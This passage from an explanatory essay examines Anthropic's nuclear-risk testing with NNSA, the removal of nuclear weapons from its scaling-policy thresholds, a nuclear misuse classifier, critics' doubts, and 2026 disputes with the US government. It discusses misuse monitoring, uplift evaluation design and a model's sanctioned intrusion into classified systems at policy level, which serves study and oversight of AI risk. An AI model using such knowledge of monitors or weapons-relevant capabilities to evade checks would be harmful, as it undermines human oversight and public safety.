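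That guess fits Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A radiological device, or even one crude nuclear bomb, could kill many people without meeting that definition. The guess fits the old CBRN-4 less well. If a model helped a hostile government build its first nuclear arsenal, that might well destabilise global systems, and it's hard to see why Anthropic would have stopped worrying about that while keeping new chemical weapons on the list.

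The argument about competitors doesn't help explain the omission, since it applies equally to biology, which stayed in the policy. Anthropic may instead have left out nuclear risk because the new policy depends on written arguments that other people can examine, and the company would struggle to write one about evidence it has never seen. There is no direct evidence for this explanation.

The change affects what would happen after a bad test result. If NNSA had found that Claude could substantially uplift a state's nuclear programme, the model would have crossed the CBRN-4 threshold under version 2.2. Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 safeguards at that threshold, though Williams and Freund point out that it never clearly defined them. Under version 3.4, the same finding would cross no threshold in the table. Anthropic could still respond, and probably would, but the policy no longer specifies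 how.

The rewrite also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. They must cover at least the dangers in the threshold table, so covering nuclear weapons is optional. Each report must give Anthropic's criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, which makes it the natural place to explain why nuclear weapons are missing. In some circumstances, an outside reviewer must read the report with almost nothing blacked out. This would do little for nuclear risk, because Anthropic has only NNSA's summary to show the reviewer.

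Anthropic's documents on individual models changed along with the policy. The chapter called "CBRN evaluations" in the Opus 4.6 card is called "CB evaluations" in the card for a later model, and Anthropic now calls its two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic's (2026) summaries of its tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, released in September and October, cover unintended behaviour by the model, AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, but do not mention nuclear risk or NNSA.

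### What still covers nuclear misuse

Nuclear risk now appears in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish one. Anthropic says its framework covers nuclear and radiological threats and includes a tiered system for evaluating what models can do.

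The law sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the RSP. It covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law lists expert-level help with a nuclear or radiological weapon as one route to such an incident. Anthropic acknowledges the difference in a footnote to the RSP and says it handles such legal definitions in separate compliance frameworks. The company may therefore have seen no need to cover nuclear weapons in the RSP as well.

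The move has advantages for the public, because Anthropic can rewrite the RSP whenever its board agrees but must keep a published framework for as long as the law stands. When it released the framework in December 2025, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". Two months later, it removed nuclear weapons from its voluntary thresholds without explaining why in the policy, but kept them in the framework that the law requires.

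Anthropic now uses both documents in its testing. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had tested the model's overall risk in several areas "as outlined in our RSP and Frontier Compliance Framework". It judged that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

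Some of the protections also survived the rewrite. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards, which originally included filters against all four kinds of CBRN weapon. But that promise covers only chemical and biological weapons, so Anthropic could weaken the nuclear filters without breaking it. The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with NNSA is separate from this promise. Anthropic deployed it in 2025 as part of its general system for identifying misuse, and can keep using it whatever the threshold table covers. Its search in July 2026 for an analyst of radiological and nuclear harms suggests that it was still policing conversations about those subjects five months after the rewrite.

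## The critics' case, and the 2026 break with the government

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, doubts that NNSA could have learned much by questioning Claude. She told *WIRED* in October 2025 that a model can't reveal nuclear secrets it was never trained on. Oliver Stephenson, who works on AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, finds the danger more plausible but wants Anthropic to describe it. The partnership still looked secure when they spoke, but four months later President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

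### Can a model reveal a secret it never learned?

Khlaaf argues that a clean test result is hard to interpret. If NNSA's staff asked Claude a thousand questions and heard nothing sensitive, that might mean that they asked the right questions and Claude is safe. But a model that lacked the information would pass a badly designed test just as easily, so the result is weak evidence that the questions were good. A filter based on such sessions would reflect what officials imagine a dangerous conversation looks like.

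Anthropic replied that it was preparing for future risks. It had given a similar reason in *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, its August 2025 post on the classifier, where it wrote that it needed to "keep a close eye" on dangerous technical knowledge as models became more capable. This is a good reason to start early, because NNSA can only notice a change if it has earlier results for comparison, but it doesn't make a clean result from an early model any more informative.

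Anthropic has also given a rough timeline for the risk. CITP Blog quotes an October 2024 statement in which the company recalled warning, about a year earlier, of real cyber and CBRN risks "within 2-3 years", meaning between late 2025 and late 2026. The cyber warning has held up well, but no public evidence supports or contradicts the nuclear one.

Stephenson gave a more direct answer to Khlaaf than Anthropic did. He suggested that AI might combine information scattered across public physics papers, in which case the training data wouldn't need to contain any secrets. The Princeton student whose paper design the government classified in the 1970s had worked only from public sources. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains why a company with no interest in weapons might build a model that could do the same. Developers train general-purpose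 models to be good at mathematics, coding and science because customers pay for those skills, some of which are also useful for weapons work.

A result from Anthropic's own Mythos model weakens Khlaaf's general premise but does not settle the nuclear case. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reported the finding in June. Senator Mark Warner, citing the general who heads the National Security Agency, had already told a hearing that the tool broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Presumably nobody had trained Mythos on those flaws, so a model can discover a secret that nobody gave it. However, a model attacking a computer gets immediate feedback on whether the attack worked, while a model reasoning about a weapon does not get such feedback.

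Khlaaf also doubts the models' accuracy. Her 2025 AI Now Institute report on AI and nuclear regulation, *Fission for Algorithms*, cites an OpenAI study in which GPT-4o and Claude each answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly. The report contrasts this with the 95–99% reliability that engineers expect of nuclear systems. Those scores are from 2024 models, which much stronger ones have replaced. The comparison also suits reactor licensing better than weapons. A team of experts could use a model that was often wrong, because they would catch many of its mistakes, whereas a novice might spend months on one.

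### Materials, industry and the missing measurements

OpenAI cited the difficulty of getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is probably the best reason to think that a chatbot adds little to the danger from terrorists. That difficulty is less reassuring about governments. Allison and Herzog point out that inspectors have focused on the production of material because it needs large facilities or gives off detectable emissions, while the final work on a weapon can happen in small laboratories that are hard to spot. A government that already had the material might therefore get the most help from a model at the stage that is hardest for outsiders to observe.

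The two political scientists also think AI could help a country produce the material and hide the work. They acknowledge a more optimistic view, which they attribute to the scholar Montgomery, that governments may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they did with complicated hardware in the past. They answer that general-purpose AI is already in wide commercial use, so most countries will have people who know how to use it.

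They built a simple model that calculates an index by subtracting the world's ability to detect a secret programme from a country's ability to hide one. They set detection at 50 and concealment at 20, so the index starts at −30, with detection well ahead. As AI advances, concealment improves along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and more slowly later. Detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis such as the 1991 discovery of Iraq's secret programme. If concealment improves fast enough, the index rises above zero and the country is more likely to succeed unnoticed.

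The exercise shows why slow-moving inspectors might fall behind, but its starting values are assumptions. Allison and Herzog call the index a heuristic that isn't meant to predict anything, and it can't measure how much help Claude gives. They also note that academics have done relatively little systematic research on whether language models could help spread nuclear weapons.

Company testing doesn't fill that gap. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) sets a CBRN threshold that includes nuclear weapons. Amazon combined automated tests with studies of how much the model helped people, but its multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge had 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and none on nuclear weapons. OpenAI's tests of o1 covered nuclear subjects but didn't measure how much further someone would get with the model's help.

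No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured nuclear uplift directly. NNSA could do so by giving two groups of physicists without security clearances the same problem, and letting only one group use a version of Claude that doesn't refuse. Weapons designers would then grade both groups' work. If access to Claude made no difference over several generations of the model, Khlaaf would have been right that there was little to find. If the group with Claude outperformed the other by a growing margin, that would support Anthropic. NNSA may already have run such a trial, but the results would almost certainly be secret. A public version could use an unclassified engineering problem of similar difficulty. It would miss whatever is specific to weapons but would still be better evidence than a quiz.

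### What outsiders have to take on trust

Stephenson welcomed cooperation between AI companies and the government, but he wanted Anthropic to specify which risk it feared. "Dangerous technical knowledge" could refer to a terrorist with a stolen radioactive source, a physicist working for a hostile government, or a student who stumbles on something secret. Each would call for different tests. If the main worry is a hostile government's programme, measuring how much Claude helps a novice makes little sense.

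Part of the answer to this question used to be in the two weapons thresholds of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic dropped nuclear weapons from them in February 2026, and its position has since been less clear than it was when Stephenson complained.

The need for secrecy justifies only some of this vagueness. NNSA has good reason to protect its list of risk indicators, because an attacker who knew them could avoid them. But Anthropic could say what kind of attacker it has in mind, and roughly what kind of help it fears, without revealing the indicators. Amazon's threshold, for example, describes a non-expert who could reliably produce and deploy a weapon with a model's instruction, and compares that help with what public tools and research already provide.

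Stephenson also worried that classification forces outsiders to trust the officials and engineers who decide what goes into the filter. If they define suspicious conversations too broadly, Anthropic may review the questions of historians, journalists and arms control researchers, who would have no way to check the criteria. If they define them too narrowly, the filter will miss real dangers, and only people with clearances could point out the gap. Anthropic's published accuracy figures don't do much to address this concern, because they measure how well the filter agrees with NNSA's labels, and Stephenson's worry is about the labels themselves.

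Nuclear engineers address a similar problem with a "safety case", which AI Now Institute describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British nuclear operators must produce one. Khlaaf has urged the AI industry to learn from such established methods of risk assessment. Anthropic and NNSA could write a safety case for Claude even if most of it had to stay classified. Reviewers with clearances who work for neither party could read it and tell the public whether they found the argument sound.

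The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a less formal approach, with regular channels for sharing information among the government, AI developers, the national laboratories and outside experts. In February 2026 it held a meeting of more than 60 people from government, industry and research, mostly about AI in military nuclear systems. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), says that policymakers often don't understand the models well enough to write precise rules, while AI developers often don't understand nuclear operations. Anthropic's arrangement with NNSA already connects most of the groups in this proposal but leaves out the independent experts, the people Stephenson's objection is about.

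### A tester that is also a customer

Khlaaf has also questioned whether private AI companies should have access to sensitive government data. In her report, she argues that a model trained on nuclear secrets would gain some of the capability those secrets provide, that attackers could extract it, and that they can always find ways around a model's safeguards. Consistent with her doubts about the tests, she thinks a model without secrets has little to leak, so the sensible policy is to keep secrets away from it.

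The tests carry less of this risk than the objection suggests, because they take place on the government's classified systems. Asking a model a question doesn't change its weights, so Claude would not learn a secret from the test unless someone later used the conversation for training. The objection applies better to other work at the laboratories, where scientists may give a model sensitive material to get help with it.

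Anthropic also does that kind of business with the Department of Energy. Lawrence Livermore, one of the three weapons laboratories, uses Claude, and Anthropic takes part in the Genesis Mission, the department's programme to speed up science with AI. NNSA is therefore judging the safety of a product that its own laboratories use. When Axios first disclosed the tests, it observed that AI companies were racing to win government contracts. A company competing for those contracts benefits from being able to say that the nuclear weapons agency has examined its model, even if the public can't see the results.

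The advisory council that Anthropic set up in August 2025 includes two former heads of NNSA, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby. Hruby ran the agency from 2021 until January 2025, including when the Claude tests began, and joined the council about seven months after leaving. There is no public evidence that either influenced the tests. Companies that work with the government often recruit former officials, and few other people understand NNSA so well. Still, a sceptic could reasonably ask for more openness about the partnership, because an official who once oversaw it now advises Anthropic.

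Anthropic may have a legal interest in the partnership too. According to CITP Blog, if a model has encoded nuclear secrets, the law might treat the model or the relevant weights as "born secret". If the developer can prevent the model from communicating those secrets, perhaps only its outputs would be treated that way. Anthropic would benefit from the second reading because it keeps Claude's weights to itself and can filter what users see. A filter that NNSA had helped to build and check would be useful evidence in a dispute over which reading applies.

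NNSA still has strong reasons of its own to test Claude rigorously. It needs to prevent a leak of weapons information, and a laboratory that relies on a model should want to know its faults. Outsiders could judge the testing better if they knew whether the officials who test Claude have any part in buying it, and whether NNSA applies the same tests to Anthropic's competitors. A record of NNSA delaying or restricting a Claude model would be even stronger evidence of rigor.

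### The order of 27 February 2026

The break began with a dispute over military use of Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that operate without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded access for every lawful purpose. Salem, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the dispute reached a crisis over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

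About an hour before Hegseth's deadline, Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and announced that no firm doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have applied to Amazon, whose classified cloud hosts the nuclear tests.

An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The word "uses" could easily cover the tests, but there is a good argument for treating them differently. An agency that distrusts a company's product has more reason to test it, and millions of people would go on using Claude whatever the government did. *Fast Company* reported fears that the break would damage research on nuclear safety. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using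 Anthropic tech* quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, as writing of the dispute that "everyone loses in the end".

Anthropic sued, and within a month Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California suspended both Trump's directive and Hegseth's label, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. Her order applied to all the agencies Anthropic had sued and to their staff, according to PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance* (2026). In August, Lin ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech, CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported.

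On 25 September, in a separate case, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a Pentagon designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Dlaude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. That reasoning has little bearing on NNSA's tests, which don't depend on Claude being reliable. Lin's August ruling remained in effect, so the Department of Energy was apparently free to keep working with Anthropic.

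Lin could stop officials from punishing Anthropic, but that did not oblige NNSA to continue a voluntary partnership. The agency could let the tests lapse by giving the staff other work or not asking for the next model, and the public might never find out.

### The June order on voluntary testing

Relations between Anthropic and the White House improved for a while after the Pentagon dispute. In early June, Trump signed an executive order to create a framework for federal agencies to examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Companies would take part voluntarily. The framework could fix a weakness in the earlier nuclear testing arrangement, since no NNSA test of Claude is known to have come before a release.

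Ten days later, the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a potential security issue. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply, though it said the concern didn't justify such a step. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a White House official saying "our hands were tied", while other sources blamed a clash of personalities and a government struggling to keep up with the technology. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

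The episode shows a risk in voluntary testing. If a company fears that one bad finding could take its products off the market within days, it has a reason to show the government less. So far Anthropic doesn't seem to have reacted that way. The Associated Press story on Mythos describes how the company and federal agencies recently worked together to look for vulnerabilities, including in classified systems, even as they fought in public and in court.

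That makes it plausible that NNSA's testing also survived, but neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said whether it stopped, continued or resumed after February. The Department of Energy doesn't seem to have published the outcome of its contract review either. It is also unclear whether NNSA has any role in the new framework, because the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about it, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

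When Anthropic last described its approach, it had no nuclear tests of its own, so it may have nothing to replace the government's tests if they did stop. It could keep running the classifier, but without NNSA's help in updating the list of warning signs for more capable models. California's law would still require the company to assess nuclear risk, which the company says is hard to do alone.
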